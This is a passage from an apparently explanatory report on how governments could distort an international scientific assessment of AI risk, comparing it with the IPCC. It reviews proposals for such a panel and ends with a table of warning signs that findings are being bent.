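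Short delays could matter much more than they do for the IPCC. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A racing state could grant access so slowly that every assessment covered an old model. It could also press for a verdict on its own systems just after a clean series of tests, or on a rival's just after an accident. The UN panel has partly addressed this problem with its short briefs, publishing the one on Hugging Face two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

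After a finding is published, a government can reject the body that produced it, as the United States did with the UN panel, or cite a report of its own. Trump has commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers. It may be frank, but it would give an American government that disliked an international finding an alternative to cite. Other governments could respond with their own tests if they had access to the models.

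### Where the climate comparison fails

Climate scientists in different countries can work from the same public measurements, and they have had decades to publish results and to criticise and repeat each other's work. Governments could argue over how the Berlin summary grouped countries, but they could not hide the emissions figures. An AI assessment depends much more on what companies and governments choose to release, so it is easier to distort before drafting begins.

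AI experts also agree much less on the central question than climate scientists do. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, discussed below, points out that they disagree most about extreme risks. A climate delegation that wants to insert doubt has to argue against a large body of evidence, while a government that wanted doubt about superintelligence could quote respected researchers on either side. Researchers have compared past projections of warming with what happened. Nobody can do the same for superintelligence, because no such system exists and experts have to extrapolate from weaker ones.

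Rapid change makes careful assessment harder. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments want reliable data before they make laws, but the technology has often changed by the time the data are available. A government can therefore always argue, often correctly, that a finding is based on older models.

AI findings are in some ways harder to bend than climate findings. A government that rejects a finding on AI can test a model and publish the result, whereas one that rejects a climate finding cannot quickly collect new global data. Testing requires access to the model, however. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, wants the EU to be able to evaluate models itself rather than rely on what developers attest. It is also concerned that European rules have little effect on downloadable models, because no one controls how copies spread. Those copies do make it easier to check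 a suspicious finding. For closed models, the University of Surrey advises governments to negotiate guaranteed access with each other rather than depend on commercial contracts.

Competition between the United States and China gives each a reason to expose a false finding of "safe" about the other's systems, but not a false finding of "unsafe". Mistakes about today's AI should also be discovered faster than mistakes about the climate, since new models and accidents appear every few months. That speed would help little with superintelligence if, as some researchers fear, people could not recover from the first serious mistake.

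The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Because so few states are essential, a racing state would have fewer governments to bargain with than in an IPCC plenary. A footnote naming it as the only objector would also be a weak threat, because a ban without the United States or China would not stop the race. But the states outside the race could publish a frank report even if both countries objected, provided neither had a veto and the experts had seen enough evidence to write it.

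### Proposals that borrow from the IPCC

Researchers began proposing an IPCC for AI before governments had set up either of the current assessments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines a Commission on Frontier AI and suggests the IPCC, the biodiversity panel IPBES, and the experts who assess the ozone layer for the Montreal Protocol as possible models. That October, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, by Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, called for a panel to assess and validate the evidence on what AI can do. Dario Amodei, who helped write the proposal, ran Anthropic, a company that the panel would have to assess.

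The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, preferred dividing the work between two bodies. The UN would produce broad reports over several years with governments deeply involved, and a separate international body would publish a narrow annual assessment of the risks of advanced AI. Carnegie warned that a purely scientific process under the UN might dilute the content on risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

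The UN panel set up in 2025 is close to what Carnegie warned against, so it offers a first test of Carnegie's predictions. The panel's preliminary report covers many subjects and gives loss of control only a few paragraphs. But the September brief is entirely about loss of control and is probably blunter than a plenary would have allowed. The prediction about legitimacy has held up better, at least for the United States. However, the United States is also leaving the IPCC, even though governments have a role there.

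Two other proposals would use existing institutions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a suggestion that government testing institutes around the world publish joint reports once or twice a year. This could expose a government that supplied selected results, because the other institutes could compare them with their own. This check would work badly if only the American institute had the newest models. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, test parts of the IPCC's process in pilot projects.

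Critics of an IPCC for AI object for different reasons. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, written after the Bletchley Park summit by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, calls the IPCC's reports "supposedly authoritative" and rejects the whole idea. Participants in a workshop on AI risk, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), found the IPCC's structure appealing but expected an AI version to face similar pressures, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. They thought the hardest problem, at least as much political as technical, was insulating the body from these pressures without losing the legitimacy that broad participation brings. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) had focused on the same balance in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*,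 while governments were still negotiating the UN panel.

### Signs of bending

An outsider could look for the following signs, all of which can also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | What it may be pushing towards | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests continue but results stop appearing | No finding, or "safe" if only good results come out later | The results would help attackers |
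| Results appear without the testing budget or settings | "Safe" if the budget was small, "unsafe" if the safeguards were off | A short summary left them out |
| A government publishes tests of its rivals' models only | "Unsafe", but only for the rivals | The rivals' models are free to download |
| The definition of superintelligence changes late in the drafting | "Safe" or "unsafe", depending on whose systems it now leaves out | Researchers use the term in different ways |
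| "We do not know" becomes "there is no evidence of danger" | "Safe" | The authors found new evidence, which they should be able to cite |
| A state calls for more research but will not name evidence that would satisfy it | No finding | The question is not yet precise enough to answer |
| A state supports a finding of "unsafe" but opposes inspections | "Unsafe", to stop rivals while it continues | It wants to protect military or commercial secrets |

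Outsiders can see several of these signs only if the assessment body publishes its drafts and the comments on them, as the IPCC does. Anyone can apply the most useful test without drafts, by asking whether a government accepts the same standard of evidence for its own systems that it demands for its rivals' systems. The American record is mixed. The centre published its criticism of DeepSeek while American companies were giving the centre unreleased models to test, but Budd's complaint suggests that the pause in June also stopped its reports on Chinese models.
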